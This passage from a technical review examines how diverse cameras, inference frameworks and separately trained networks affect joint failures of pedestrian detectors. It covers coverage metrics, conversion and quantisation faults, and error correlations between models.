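Extra cameras raised Cov_OD less than extra models did. With YOLOv8n on every camera, going from one camera to five raised Cov_OD from 0.806 to 0.903. Adding a second model, RT-DETR, to the centre camera raised it to 0.904, and five models reached 0.956. The mAP of the camera system fell from 0.522 with one camera to 0.387 with five under the affirmative rule and 0.308 under the unanimous rule. Part of this fall may come from the scoring, which compared every camera's detections with the objects visible in the centre view. An object seen from 60 centimetres to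 the side appears in a slightly different place, so an accurate box can fail the IoU test.

Across the 35 groups of three, Cov_OD had a correlation of 0.72 with mAP under the affirmative rule, 0.61 under consensus and 0.41 under the unanimous rule. The correlations for Cer_OD under the same rules were 0.12, −0.10 and 0.47. Nagao and Machida therefore recommend the affirmative or consensus rule when Cov_OD or the gap is high, and the unanimous rule when Cer_OD is high. Their tables do not support using the unanimous rule when Cer_OD is high, because it had a lower mAP than the affirmative rule in all 56 pairs and groups of three, including those with the highest Cer_OD.

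Their rule for choosing a third model is to take the one with the lowest Cer_OD with both existing models. When the existing models are FCOS and SSD, the rule favours RT-DETR, which does produce the best group of three, with a Cov_OD of 0.947. The rule is less accurate at ranking the other candidates. YOLOv5n has the next lowest Cer_OD overall, yet it comes fourth of the five candidates, at 0.937. Adding up each candidate's Cov_OD with FCOS and with SSD also picks RT-DETR, and it ranks the other four more accurately. Cer_OD is low for any model that makes many errors, so it is a doubtful guide to whether those errors differ from the other models' errors.

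### Where a high coverage score misleads

Cov_OD rises with accuracy as well as with diversity. The pair RetinaNet and FCOS has slightly higher coverage than the pair RT-DETR and SSD, although it shares a larger part of its errors, because it makes fewer errors overall. This is reasonable for safety, which depends on how many objects both channels get wrong. But developers cannot tell from Cov_OD alone whether a pair is diverse or just accurate, so they also need the share of errors that the two detectors have in common.

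Cov_OD can rise because a detector gets worse. In the example with the dog, suppose one detector also reports a pedestrian where there is none. O(x) now has four items, and the dog is still the only one that both detectors get wrong, so Cov_OD increases from 2/3 to 3/4. With five such false alarms it would be 7/8, though neither detector has found anything more. The share of errors in common has the same problem, as it falls from 1/2 to 1/3 with one false alarm. Testers who care mainly about missed people should calculate the double-fault rate from misses alone.

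The measure gives credit for a false alarm raised by only one detector, because a voting rule might discard it, and for an object found by only one detector, because a voting rule might keep it. To do both, the rule would need information about which detector is right. With two channels, the affirmative rule keeps both kinds of box and the unanimous rule discards both. FCOS and SSD have the highest coverage of any pair, but their combined mAP is 0.551 under the affirmative rule and 0.445 under the unanimous rule, both lower than the 0.570 that FCOS scores alone.

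Machida found the same problem with classifiers for handwritten digits. The best of three models, a neural network, classified 98.91% of 10,000 digits correctly. At least one of the three was right on 99.34% of the digits, but a majority vote would have been right on only 98.07%. According to the published counts, the two weaker models would have corrected 20 of the network's errors but outvoted it on 104 digits it had classified correctly.

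All the figures for Cov_OD come from one simulated town, and Nagao and Machida say they have yet to test the measures on real datasets such as KITTI and COCO. There is some evidence from real photographs for a related measure, focal diversity, which rises as the detectors' failures become less correlated. Wu, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness*, calculated it for combinations drawn from six detectors on COCO. A pair of EfficientDet versions scored 0, while one of those versions paired with DetectoRS scored 0.91. The three detectors had nearly the same mAP individually, between 50.1% and 50.8%. The EfficientDet pair reached 51.4% when combined. The more diverse pair reached 53.4%, slightly more than all six detectors together. Their results on a second dataset, PASCAL VOC, are less informative because the least diverse pair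 there also contained the weakest detector.

Small differences between scores may be noise. Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, drawing many random samples from the test results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the measure for each. In their simulations, the 95% confidence interval for κ was about 0.2 wide after 400 trials, and wider for very accurate systems. If two channels each miss ten of 1,000 pedestrians, each additional shared miss raises κ by 0.1. If they share none, Q is −1, the value for perfectly complementary channels, but independent channels would also share none in about nine tests out of ten.

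Neighbouring frames from one drive often show the same objects in the same light, so the 2,000 images from Town03 contain less evidence than 2,000 independent images would. The difference in Cov_OD between FCOS with SSD (0.9294) and FCOS with YOLOv11n (0.9284) is too small to prefer one pair over the other. Testers who bootstrap such data should resample whole drives or stretches of road, because resampling single pedestrians would make the result look more certain than it is.

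## Different inference frameworks

Running two channels in different inference frameworks usually takes the least work of the three kinds of diversity, because developers can convert a network they already have. It protects against mistakes in the software that runs the network. Its value depends on how common those mistakes are and how much code the two frameworks share.

*Benchmarking Edge Inference Strategies for Deep Learning Models in Industrial Machine Vision* (2026) compares four frameworks. Many developers train their networks in PyTorch, which can also run them. ONNX Runtime runs networks in the ONNX format on many kinds of hardware, OpenVINO is Intel's framework for its own processors, and TensorRT is for NVIDIA chips. Other frameworks, such as LiteRT and ExecuTorch, are made for phones.

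### From the model file to the boxes

Developers first export the trained network to a file, which lists its operators (convolutions, additions and so on) and its weights. To export from PyTorch, a program often runs the network once on a sample input and records the operators it executes. If the network's code branches depending on the image, the recording contains only the branch taken for the sample input.

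The inference framework then reads the file. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) reports a case where the export finished without an error message but LiteRT could not load the resulting file. This kind of fault is easy to notice and appears before the vehicle moves.

Frameworks have different sets of operators, so software has to translate between them when a model is exported or loaded. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a PyTorch function that finds the largest value in each row, for which ONNX needs two operators. A translation can produce the wrong type of number or the wrong array shape. The paper also cites a bug report about a network whose prediction changed after conversion.

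Next, the framework makes the network faster by fusing operators. Many networks follow a convolution with batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by γ and adds β. After training these are all constants, so the framework can fold them into the convolution's weight w and bias b:

γ·(w·x + b − μ)/σ + β = (γw/σ)·x + (γ(b − μ)/σ + β)

Folding a constant into a calculation doesn't change the result in exact arithmetic. But if the framework folds in the wrong constant, every later layer receives wrong values. Frameworks also reorder calculations, which changes the rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

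For each operator, the framework picks a kernel, a routine that performs the calculation on a particular processor. There are often several to choose from. *ML-EXray* (2021) compared fast kernels with simple reference kernels on image classifiers that used 8-bit numbers. With some versions of the MobileNet network, the reference kernels worked but the fast ones could give invalid or constant output. With another version, even the reference kernels had 0% accuracy. *ML-EXray* suggests that the two sets of kernels may differ in how they handle overflow, which occurs when a number is too large for its format.

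Many frameworks can also lower the precision of a network's numbers to save time and memory. For 8-bit integers (INT8), the converter runs a few hundred calibration images through the network to find the range of values in each layer. If the values in a layer lie between −6 and 6, the converter divides that range into 255 steps of about 0.05, and the converted network clips anything outside it to −6 or 6. If all the calibration images were taken in daytime, the network could therefore clip values that occur only at night.

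Finally, post-processing turns the network's output into detections. It applies the confidence threshold and, where several boxes overlap strongly, keeps only the one with the highest score. If the overlap limit is too strict, this step deletes the box of a child standing close to a parent, even though the network detected both.

### One trained network in two frameworks

Developers can convert one trained network to run in two frameworks, or train a separate network in each. Conversion exposes faults in the frameworks, but both versions keep the errors that the network learned in training.

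Suppose two channels run the same trained network in different frameworks. The network misses 1% of pedestrians, and faults in each framework independently cause it to miss another 0.01%. A single channel therefore misses about 1.01%. If the vehicle brakes when either channel detects a pedestrian, the pair still misses 1%, plus about one pedestrian in 100 million because both frameworks fail at once. Adding the second framework removes almost all the misses caused by framework faults, but only about one in a hundred of all misses.

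Rane converted four image classifiers and one sentiment classifier for ExecuTorch, LiteRT, ONNX Runtime and TensorRT, and compared their decisions with PyTorch's on 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit precision reproduced every PyTorch decision, including the wrong ones.

The largest difference between raw outputs in these conversions was 0.0045. If a detector turns raw outputs into confidence scores with the usual logistic function, a difference of this size would change the score by at most about 0.001. One framework would then detect a pedestrian that the other missed only if the score was within about 0.001 of the threshold.

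Such close agreement also suggests that framework faults are rare in well-known networks, although the test is too small to rule them out. No decisions changed in 7,854 images, but the true rate of changed decisions for each classifier could still be as high as 0.04%, or one image in 2,500. A camera that records 30 images per second produces a million in about nine hours, so a fault affecting one image in a million could matter on the road without appearing in a test of this size.

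Earlier studies mostly agree. *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* (2022) trained five networks in each of two frameworks and converted all ten. Accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places in ONNX Runtime and changed by at most 0.03 percentage points in Apple's Core ML.

*An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (Guo, Chen et al., 2019) reports the best-known exception. When the image classifier ResNet-20 was converted from TensorFlow to CNTK, a Microsoft framework, its accuracy fell from 82.66% to 74.35%, although the weights were identical. For one image, TensorFlow's highest output was 5.76 for label 0 ("aeroplane"), while CNTK's was 4.97 for label 8 ("ship"). In an early layer, the two frameworks' outputs differed only around the seventh decimal place.

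Guo and colleagues concluded that small computing differences had grown from layer to layer. Rane's results cast doubt on this explanation. ResNet-50 has more than twice as many layers, yet none of the 34 strict 32-bit conversions changed its decisions or shifted any raw output by more than 0.0045. By contrast, the output for label 0 in the aeroplane image differed by 3.8. A fault in the conversion of a particular layer seems more likely. Whatever the cause, a TensorFlow channel beside the CNTK channel would have given the right answer on many of the images misclassified because of the conversion.

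### Reduced precision and borderline images

Converting a network to lower precision does change some of its decisions. When Rane converted ResNet-50 to INT8 for ONNX Runtime, 4.07% of its decisions changed, or about 320 images, while its accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points. The conversion corrected 102 of the PyTorch model's errors and introduced 114 new ones. In the other hundred or so images where the decision changed, one wrong label must have replaced another.

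Little of this apparent diversity comes from the framework. Two INT8 versions for ONNX Runtime, calibrated on different sets of 256 images, disagreed with each other on 3.44% of the images. The changes were also concentrated on images for which PyTorch gave the top classes similar probabilities. In a typical case, PyTorch gave a dog a probability of 0.14 of being a golden retriever and 0.12 of being a cocker spaniel, and the LiteRT version reversed the order. For a detector, the equivalent is probably a pedestrian whose score is just below the threshold. Developers could detect many of these pedestrians by lowering the threshold slightly, without a second framework.

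Sometimes INT8 conversion fails completely. TensorRT's version of the EfficientNet classifier changed 98% of the decisions, while ExecuTorch's version of the same network changed 17%. A second framework would reveal such a failure, but so would an ordinary accuracy test before release.

Developers may also lower the precision without meaning to. By default, TensorRT can use the TF32 format, which rounds numbers more coarsely than true 32-bit arithmetic. In Rane's tests, TF32 changed nine of one classifier's 7,854 decisions. Anyone comparing two frameworks nominally at 32 bits should check this setting first.

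### How often converters and frameworks go wrong

Jajal and colleagues analysed 200 resolved bug reports, half from the PyTorch-to-ONNX converter and half from the TensorFlow-to-ONNX converter. They traced 148 (74%) to node conversion, the step that translates operators. The most common symptom was a crash, in 56% of the reports. In another 33%, the converter produced a formally valid model that computed incorrect results, which is much more dangerous in a vehicle because no crash reveals the error.

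These figures are shares of reported bugs, so they do not give the probability that a conversion fails. Jajal and colleagues measured this by converting real models from a public collection and comparing their outputs before and after. By a very strict standard for how much outputs may differ, 20 of 1,605 models (about 1%) behaved incorrectly. Among 3,544 randomly generated networks, 320 (9%) did. A developer with an unusual architecture therefore has more to gain from a second framework than one who uses a standard detector.

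Two frameworks that load the same ONNX file both reproduce the converter's errors. To protect against these errors, developers have to load the models by different routes, for example by exporting one channel's model to ONNX and running the other's directly in PyTorch.

Faults inside the frameworks are also easy to find. In two weeks of automated testing, *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) found 56 previously unknown bugs, 40 in the compiler TVM and 16 in ONNX Runtime. Developers had confirmed 42 of the 56 by publication.

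A common way to find such bugs is differential testing, in which testers run the same model and inputs on two implementations and investigate any disagreement, without needing to know the right answer. *Mind the Gap* (Wen, Ma et al., 2025) applied this to chips from five manufacturers, using PyTorch on all of them. It tested 100,000 models generated by joining random pieces of about 4,000 real ones. Outputs matched those from an NVIDIA chip in 99.8% of cases on AMD, 99.6% on Intel, 95% on Huawei and 86% on a Mac. Causes of disagreement included faulty operators, different treatment of exceptional values and a different order of instructions.

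The experiment shows that the same framework can compute different results on different chips, and even on the same chip. On the Huawei and Mac hardware, about 1.1% of models gave different results after PyTorch compiled them for speed. The models and inputs were random, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how often a trained detector would go wrong.

With differential testing, developers can compare two frameworks in the laboratory, correct the faults and install only one in the vehicle. Rane found that a small test set, the 200 images on which PyTorch's two highest probabilities were closest together, is enough to detect many conversion faults. All 40 converted classifiers that changed at least 0.5% of the decisions on the full set also changed at least one decision on these 200 images. Laboratory tests are less likely to find faults that depend on rare images or on the timing of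 other programs, so a second framework running in the vehicle could still help against those.

### Training a network in each framework

If developers train a separate network in each framework, the networks can also differ in what they learn. Most of this benefit comes from training the networks separately, which developers could also do in one framework. The second framework adds protection against faults in the training software. These are hard to notice because a faulty training run often finishes normally and produces a slightly worse network.

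Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, applied differential testing to a whole training process. They trained a small language model on medical questions in PyTorch and again in numbat, a framework they wrote from scratch in the programming language Zig. At 42 points during training, they compared the two models' loss, a measure of prediction error, on text not used for training. The average difference was 0.134%. Earlier comparisons had exposed 17 faults that they had not found with a single implementation.

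The most harmful fault was in the layout of the training text, outside the numerical code. One program used a different layout from the one the original model had learned, which raised the loss by 0.15, about 500 times the effect of the arithmetic faults. Four other faults appeared only when Tran and Dang called numbat from additional programming languages. Go, for example, can move a running task from one processor thread to another, and the task then lacked a setting that numbat had stored for the first thread.

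Tran and Dang (2026), in *Numbat*, also used the same framework to train an object detector, which is closer to pedestrian detection than a language model is. The detector has the architecture of YOLOv8m, a medium-sized YOLO detector, and reached an mAP of 49.6% on the COCO dataset, compared with a published 50.2% for the original. Comparison with the original software revealed ten silent differences in the training procedure and a bug in numbat's JPEG reader, which had changed pixels by 9 to 20 brightness levels on average. A detector trained on distorted images could have weaknesses that no test of its arithmetic would explain.

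However, numbat is a good test of PyTorch but a poor source of diversity, because Tran and Dang deliberately copied PyTorch's default settings and treated the original detector software as the specification. They looked for a fault wherever numbat behaved differently. Two networks with the same architecture, training images and procedure are likely to find many of the same pedestrians difficult, whichever framework trained them. The similar mAP scores cannot show whether the numbat and PyTorch networks have difficulty with the same pedestrians.

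Guo and colleagues compared networks trained with the same settings in four frameworks. The accuracy of one classifier, VGG-16, ranged from 82.77% in CNTK to 86.52% in MXNet. Training the same network twice in one framework also gives different results, so the range does not measure the effect of the framework alone.

### What two frameworks still share

Two frameworks with different names can share much of their code. Guo and colleagues ran ResNet-20 in Chrome, Firefox and Safari, and its accuracy fell from 82.66% to 77.08% in all three. The browsers come from different companies, but all of them ran the network with TensorFlow.js, so a vote between them would not have recovered the lost accuracy.

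Different frameworks often use the same or closely related kernels. ExecuTorch and LiteRT, for example, both rely on XNNPACK-style kernels. In Rane's experiment, INT8 conversion changed about 190 of ResNet-50's decisions in each framework. If the changes had been independent, they would have overlapped on about five images, but the actual overlap was roughly 150, or 31.8 times as large. Rane also cites a 2026 study by Shin that ran one INT8 model on seven kinds of hardware and found identical decisions only where two of them used the same integer kernel. The choice of kernel may therefore matter more than the choice of framework.

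Inference frameworks on an NVIDIA graphics chip can hardly avoid NVIDIA's software. Even numbat uses NVIDIA's cuBLAS library for matrix calculations, cuDNN for some convolutions and an NVIDIA compiler for some of its kernels. All frameworks on the chip also depend on its driver. Tran and Dang point out that, in their language-model experiment, calling the same kernels from six programming languages tests the arithmetic only once.

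Compilers are becoming a more important shared cause of failure. At the Safety Critical Systems Club's seminar *New Developments in Rail Safety Systems* (Munich, 2025), Jelena Frtunikj of NVIDIA described how developers of safety-critical systems are moving from fixed libraries of kernels to compilers that generate custom kernels for each network. Engineers can review a fixed library once and use it for many networks, but they have to trust or check the code a compiler generates for each one. Two frameworks that use the same compiler can also receive the same faulty kernel.

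Developers can also undo the separation if they write the code that resizes images and filters boxes only once and call it from both channels. If the shared filter deletes the box around a child standing close to a parent, both channels miss the child, even if everything between the camera image and the raw network output is different.

### Attacks on the framework

An attacker who gets a manipulated file or input into the vehicle's computer may be able to exploit a programming error in the framework. Memory errors are a particular concern. In a buffer overflow, for instance, a program writes beyond the memory reserved for it, which can let an attacker run their own code. *NeuRI* (2023), a method for testing TensorFlow and PyTorch, includes special tools to detect memory errors because they do not always cause a crash. The seven PyTorch flaws that Wen and colleagues found included invalid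 memory accesses and endless loops in the compiler.

A second framework can contain the damage, provided it does not have the same flaw and the channels are properly isolated. If both channels run in a single process, an attacker who takes over one can reach the other's memory. Even with isolation, flaws in a shared driver or library affect both channels.

The second framework also gives attackers more code to search. Suppose each framework has a 10% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, independently of the other. The chance that both are vulnerable is 1%, but the chance that at least one is vulnerable rises from 10% to 19%. If the vehicle brakes when either channel reports a pedestrian, an attacker has to compromise both channels to hide someone, but only one to cause a sudden stop on a motorway. One is also enough for an attacker looking for a way into the rest of the vehicle's computer.

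An adversarial attack makes small changes to an image so that the network misreads it, and it does not need a software flaw to work. *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* found that converted networks were generally about as resistant to such attacks as the originals, with Core ML versions somewhat more vulnerable. The weakness is in the trained weights, which are copied during conversion.

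### Proposals for safety functions

*Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, Jamie Bell's 2019 doctoral thesis, suggests using different frameworks in an orchard robot for safety, with TensorFlow for the camera network and Caffe, an older framework, for the lidar network. A separate safety controller would receive the results and could stop the robot. Bell's risk assessment called for one of the two highest reliability levels in ISO 13849-1, a machinery safety standard that recommends diversity and redundancy against common-cause failures.

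Bell did not test the effect of using two frameworks. The channels in this design also have different sensors and networks, so it would be hard to tell how much the frameworks contribute. One lidar channel, meant for the robot's microcontroller, needs no inference framework, so a fault in Caffe, TensorFlow or a graphics library cannot disable it. It detects the strong reflections from high-visibility vests, so it cannot help someone who isn't wearing one. In tests within 4 metres, it found every vest and raised no false alarms.

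Gujarati, Gopalakrishnan and Pattabiraman (2020) argue more generally in *N-Version Programming for ML Components* that extra versions of machine-learning components require computing time instead of programmers' work. Developers can train different networks or use PyTorch, TensorFlow and TVM to produce different execution plans (different sequences of calculations for the same task). Gujarati et al. therefore suggest running tens or even hundreds of versions.

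To estimate the benefit, they modelled a speech recogniser that is right 77.4% of the time on intact hardware and gets worse as permanent hardware faults accumulate:

R(x) = 77.4% × e^(−0.11x)

Here x is the number of faults. They divided each version into a part shared by all versions and a part that differs, and called the weight of the differing part the diversity percentage. When this was 50% and two agreeing versions were enough for a decision, reliability kept improving as they increased the number of versions to 64.

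The 50% is an assumption, and Gujarati and colleagues leave open whether real systems can achieve it. Different execution plans could plausibly help against the hardware faults in the model, because a broken circuit would corrupt different calculations in each plan. They would do little about the 22.6% of errors that the recogniser makes on intact hardware. If the recogniser behaves like the networks in Rane's experiment, every converted copy will repeat those errors. The argument is therefore much stronger for separately trained networks than for one network with several execution plans.

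No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of different frameworks on detector failures. Rane's experiment comes closest, but it used classifiers, which have no boxes to place or filter. A direct test would run one trained detector in two frameworks, with two copies in a single framework as a control, and count the pedestrians that each pair misses. With correct software and 32-bit precision, the two pairs would probably miss almost exactly the same people. A more informative test would plant known converter and kernel faults in one channel and count how many of the resulting misses the other channel avoids.

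## Different model variants for the same task

A network keeps the errors it learned in training when it runs in a second inference framework, but a second network may have learned different ones. Two networks for the same task are different model variants if they differ in initial weights, architecture, training data or training objective. Developers can change any of these without modifying the camera or the rest of the vehicle, but it is difficult to know which changes will make the second network miss different people from the first.

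### How each change could affect the misses

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, so two runs with different starting weights produce different networks even if everything else is the same. Because both networks learn from the same examples, their detections will probably differ mainly for people whose confidence scores are close to the threshold.

The architecture determines how a network processes an image. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one, while a single-stage detector such as YOLO does both in one pass. If the first stage proposes no region around a child, the second stage cannot find the child. Chan, Gujarati and colleagues tested both types in *Evaluating the Effect of Common Annotation Faults on Object Detection Techniques*. Faster R-CNN had a lower mAP than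 a version of YOLOv3 on street photographs (34.6% against 43.5%) but a higher one on chest X-rays (23.2% against 19.4%). They suggest that two-stage detectors have trouble with images that contain many objects. This explains the result on the street photographs, which average 7.2 objects each, better than the result on the X-rays, which still average 5.4.

New training data can change which scenes are difficult for a network. A network trained only on summer streets may miss a person under an umbrella whom a network trained on rainy streets would detect.

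The training objective, or loss, is the number that training is meant to reduce. A common choice is cross-entropy, −log(p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Focal loss multiplies this by (1 − p)^γ, usually with γ = 2, which cuts the loss to a hundredth when p = 0.9 but only to about half when p = 0.3. Training therefore concentrates on difficult examples, which could help the network detect half-hidden people but make it worse elsewhere. When Chan and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN with focal loss, its mAP on the street photographs fell from 34.6% to 30.6%.

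### Error correlations between small classifiers

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic measured the effect of three of these changes. They trained pairs of small image classifiers on handwritten letters from EMNIST and on CIFAR10, which has colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes.

Within each pair of networks, they separately kept or changed the training images, the architecture and the initialiser (the rule for drawing the random starting weights). When the images differed, each network got a separate half of the training set. The second architecture had three convolutional layers instead of two. They trained all eight combinations ten times, and the table shows the averages for five of the combinations.

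| What differs within the pair | EMNIST: error correlation | EMNIST: accuracy | CIFAR10: error correlation | CIFAR10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.73 | 72.3% |
| Initialiser | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.74 | 72.2% |
| Architecture | 0.71 | 91.1% | 0.74 | 72.1% |
| Training images | 0.58 | 89.7% | 0.66 | 66.1% |
| All three | 0.58 | 89.6% | 0.65 | 66.3% |

Exact copies would have a correlation of 1, so the random differences between two training runs already reduce it to about 0.7. Neither the extra layer nor a different initialiser has any further effect; the initialiser only changes the distribution of the starting weights from uniform to normal. Separate training images lower the correlation, but a statistical test still rejected independence in every case.

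Training the networks on separate images lowered the correlation but did not make the pairs safer, because the networks also became less accurate. The joint-failure formula gives a joint error rate of about 6.5% on the letters, whether or not the networks share training images. On CIFAR10, separating the images raises the joint error rate from about 22% to 26%.

It is unclear why accuracy fell. According to the paper, every network was trained on only half of the images, to keep the comparison fair. Networks trained on different halves should then be as accurate as networks trained on the same half, but a drop of six percentage points on CIFAR10 looks more like the result of halving the training data. If so, developers could avoid the loss by collecting new images for the second channel instead of dividing the ones they have. If accuracy on EMNIST stayed at 91.2%, a correlation of 0.58 would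 reduce joint errors from 6.5% to 5.4%.

Gottschalk and colleagues also tested whether errors are independent among images of similar difficulty. They used the networks' uncertainty as a stand-in for difficulty. Uncertainty is low when a network gives nearly all the probability to one class. They sorted the images by the two networks' combined uncertainty and divided them into eight equal groups. In the most uncertain group, the correlations were between 0.23 and 0.45. In the four most confident EMNIST groups, they were at least 0.96.

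Confident networks make few errors, so the high figures may rest on only a few images, some of which could have wrong labels. But they suggest that when both networks are confident and one is wrong, the other is nearly always wrong too. This is the worst kind of joint failure for a vehicle, because neither a disagreement nor a low score reveals it.

### Training networks to make different errors

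If separately trained models make correlated errors, developers can try to reduce the correlation directly. Gottschalk and colleagues trained two networks together and added a penalty, scaled by a weight λ, to the loss. Whenever one network gave a wrong answer, the penalty for the other was −log(1 − q), where q was the probability it gave to the same wrong answer. Before scaling, the penalty is 2.3 if q is 0.9, but only 0.1 if q is 0.1.

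The best setting on EMNIST was λ = 7.5, which lowered the error correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's joint accuracy by almost one percentage point from 93.5%. With λ = 200, the correlation fell below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy dropped from 91% to 72%.

In an experiment with five networks, such training with a large penalty lowered the mean correlation from 0.67 for separately trained networks to 0.43, but largely by making some of the networks much less accurate. One network kept an accuracy of 91%, while the others fell to 73%, 60%, 51% and 39%. A smaller penalty raised the share of letters that at least one network read correctly from 96% to 97%, but lowered the share that at least three read correctly from 92% to 90%. Decorrelation therefore helped slightly if one correct channel was enough, but hurt if the system needed a majority. A different penalty, applied to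 the correlation itself, made the correlation negative but improved the group's results less.

A detector that has to choose between just "person" and "background" can avoid the other network's wrong answer only by giving the right one. The penalty would then act as extra weight on the people the other network misses. Aldomà, Brando and colleagues pursue a similar aim through the training data in *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*. They trained one network on German road signs and a separate program to predict when that network would be wrong. They then trained a second network only on the images the program had rejected.

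Of the 12,630 test images, the program passed 5,272 to the second network. The second network was right on 35% of those that the first would have misread and on 29% of those that the first would have read correctly, so the errors on these images were slightly negatively correlated, which is rare. However, both networks were poor. The first was right on only 62.5% of all the test images. In *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data*, Chan, Narayanan and colleagues trained seven ordinary classifiers on the same kind of signs, and the best reached 94.7%. A strong first network would leave fewer and harder images for the second to learn from, and the effect might disappear.

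Training networks on different inputs also kept the error correlation low, even without the decorrelation penalty. Gottschalk and colleagues rotated three-dimensional point clouds of digits to five angles and trained one network on the flat image from each angle. The mean error correlation was only 0.24. Each network was much weaker than those for letters, with accuracies between 70% and 82%, but at least one was right on 97% of the digits. At least three were right on 82%, compared with 90% for independent networks of the same accuracy. Adding the decorrelation penalty did not improve the results further.

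Some of this diversity probably exists because each view hides part of the digit, which also explains the low accuracy. A second camera on a vehicle would involve a similar trade-off. It might have a clear view of a child whom a parked car hides from the first camera, but a worse view of someone else.

### Changing the algorithm, the architecture or the image

Machida compared models that differ by more than an extra layer. One experiment compared the convolutional network for handwritten digits with two models that are not neural networks: a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible gap. Another used two more neural networks, one without convolutional layers and one with an additional convolutional layer. In a third, the original network also processed altered copies of each image.

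The original network misread 109 of the 10,000 test digits. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows how many of those errors each alternative repeated.

| Second channel | Digits it misread | Repeated errors, out of 109 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 293 | 82 |
| Support vector machine | 296 | 73 |
| Network without convolutional layers | 155 | 56 |
| Network with an additional convolutional layer | 89 | 46 |
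| Same network, digit moved by two pixels | 393 | 70 |
| Same network, digit rotated by 20 degrees | 691 | 76 |
| Same network, image with added noise | 128 | 93 |

The first four alternatives all have an error correlation of between 0.40 and 0.46 with the original network. A different algorithm was therefore no more independent than another neural network, which suggests that many of the shared errors come from digits that are hard to read by any method. The most useful alternative to pair with the original network was the most accurate one. A majority vote between the three neural networks would still not have improved on the best one alone, because at least two of them were wrong on 90 digits and the best one was wrong on 89.

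Altering the image avoids the need for a second network, but the results were mixed. Machida repeated the experiments with Belgian traffic signs, including 45 images of stop signs. The original network misread three of these, and it misread the same three when they were moved, rotated or given added noise. The network without convolutional layers read all 45 correctly, although it made nearly twice as many errors on traffic signs overall. On images of the digit zero, the same type of network made every error the other two made, and more. A weak network can therefore help with one class of object but not with another. For a safety function, developers should count how often the variants miss the same objects among those that matter, although 45 images are too few to decide which variant to use.

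### From classifiers to detectors

These experiments show that networks can fail together even if developers train them separately, but the results are a poor guide to how strongly the errors of two pedestrian detectors will correlate. A detector has to find an object, place a box around it and distinguish it from everything else in the street, as well as name it. The classifiers in the correlation experiment were also tiny, and their error rates of 9% to 34% are far too high for a safety function.

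The finding about architecture is the least likely to carry over, because adding one layer is a much smaller change than switching to another family of detectors. A rough conversion of Nagao and Machida's published scores gives an error correlation of about 0.7 for two similar YOLO detectors but 0.2 for FCOS and SSD, although false alarms, which different detectors seldom share, lower these figures. FCOS and SSD also have different backbones, so the rest of their architecture may not fully explain the lower correlation.

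Different architectures can still learn to recognise the same visual features. In *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) compared YOLOv5, SSD and Faster R-CNN, all trained on COCO. They searched the layers of each network for recurring patterns of activity and marked the parts of the image where each pattern was strong. They counted two patterns from different networks as the same concept if the marked areas were nearly the same.

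With photographs of celebrities' faces, the best-matching layers of all three detectors contained the same five concepts: hair, upper face, lower face, neck and background. With the more varied COCO photographs, all three had matching concepts for legs, head and background, but some other patterns had no counterparts. Similar concepts appeared at about the same relative depth in each network, such as halfway through, regardless of the number of layers.

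Hiding people's legs could plausibly weaken all three detectors at once if they all recognise people by their heads and legs, but Mikriukov and colleagues did not test this. They compared the detectors' concepts, not their errors, and two networks that both represent legs may depend on them to different degrees. They also used only people whose boxes covered at least 20,000 pixels, about 100 by 200, so the results provide little evidence about distant pedestrians. All three detectors had learned from COCO, so the similarity could come from the shared images as much as from any general tendency of neural networks.

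### Faulty labels

Networks trained on the same labels can learn the same mistakes. Chan, Gujarati and colleagues cite an analysis that found faults in 37% of COCO's object annotations. To measure the effect of such faults, they damaged the labels of street photographs from COCO, scenes from the CARLA driving simulator and chest X-rays. They gave objects the wrong class, a class from an unrelated category or a badly placed box, and they also deleted annotations or added redundant ones. They then trained two versions of YOLOv3 and one Faster R-CNN on the damaged labels and combined their outputs by majority vote.

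The usual accuracy score, mAP, understated the damage. When 10% of the objects in the street photographs had the wrong class label, the mAP of one YOLOv3 detector fell only from 0.43 to 0.39, although it labelled a person as a train in one test image. Chan and colleagues therefore devised a score that excludes objects the detector also got wrong after training on the original labels, and weights confusion between unrelated categories, such as person and train, four times as heavily as confusion between related classes. The same detector fell from 0.49 to 0.34 on this score. Redundant boxes did the least harm. Badly placed boxes led to more confusion between unrelated categories, especially for small objects such as people and stop signs.

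The combined system was the most robust overall, scoring 34% higher on average than the individual detectors. But Faster R-CNN alone did better on the simulated scenes, probably because the two weaker YOLO detectors could outvote it in the combined system.

The classifier experiments by Chan, Narayanan and colleagues help explain why a vote can work even when every network learns from the same faulty labels. With 30% of the CIFAR10 labels wrong, a vote between seven networks was right on 79.9% of the test images, compared with 72.7% for the best single network. With the original labels, the vote was worse than the best network, at 90.3% against 92.8%. The networks rarely agreed on a wrong answer. In one example, with half the labels wrong, four of the seven networks misclassified a 70 km/h speed limit sign, but they gave different wrong answers, so comparing their outputs would have revealed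 the problem.

However, these faults were random, which makes them relatively easy to outvote. If 30% of cat pictures are mislabelled and the wrong labels are spread evenly over nine other classes, each wrong label appears on about 3% of the pictures, while 70% are correctly labelled "cat". A network can still learn what a cat looks like, and different networks will learn different parts of the noise.

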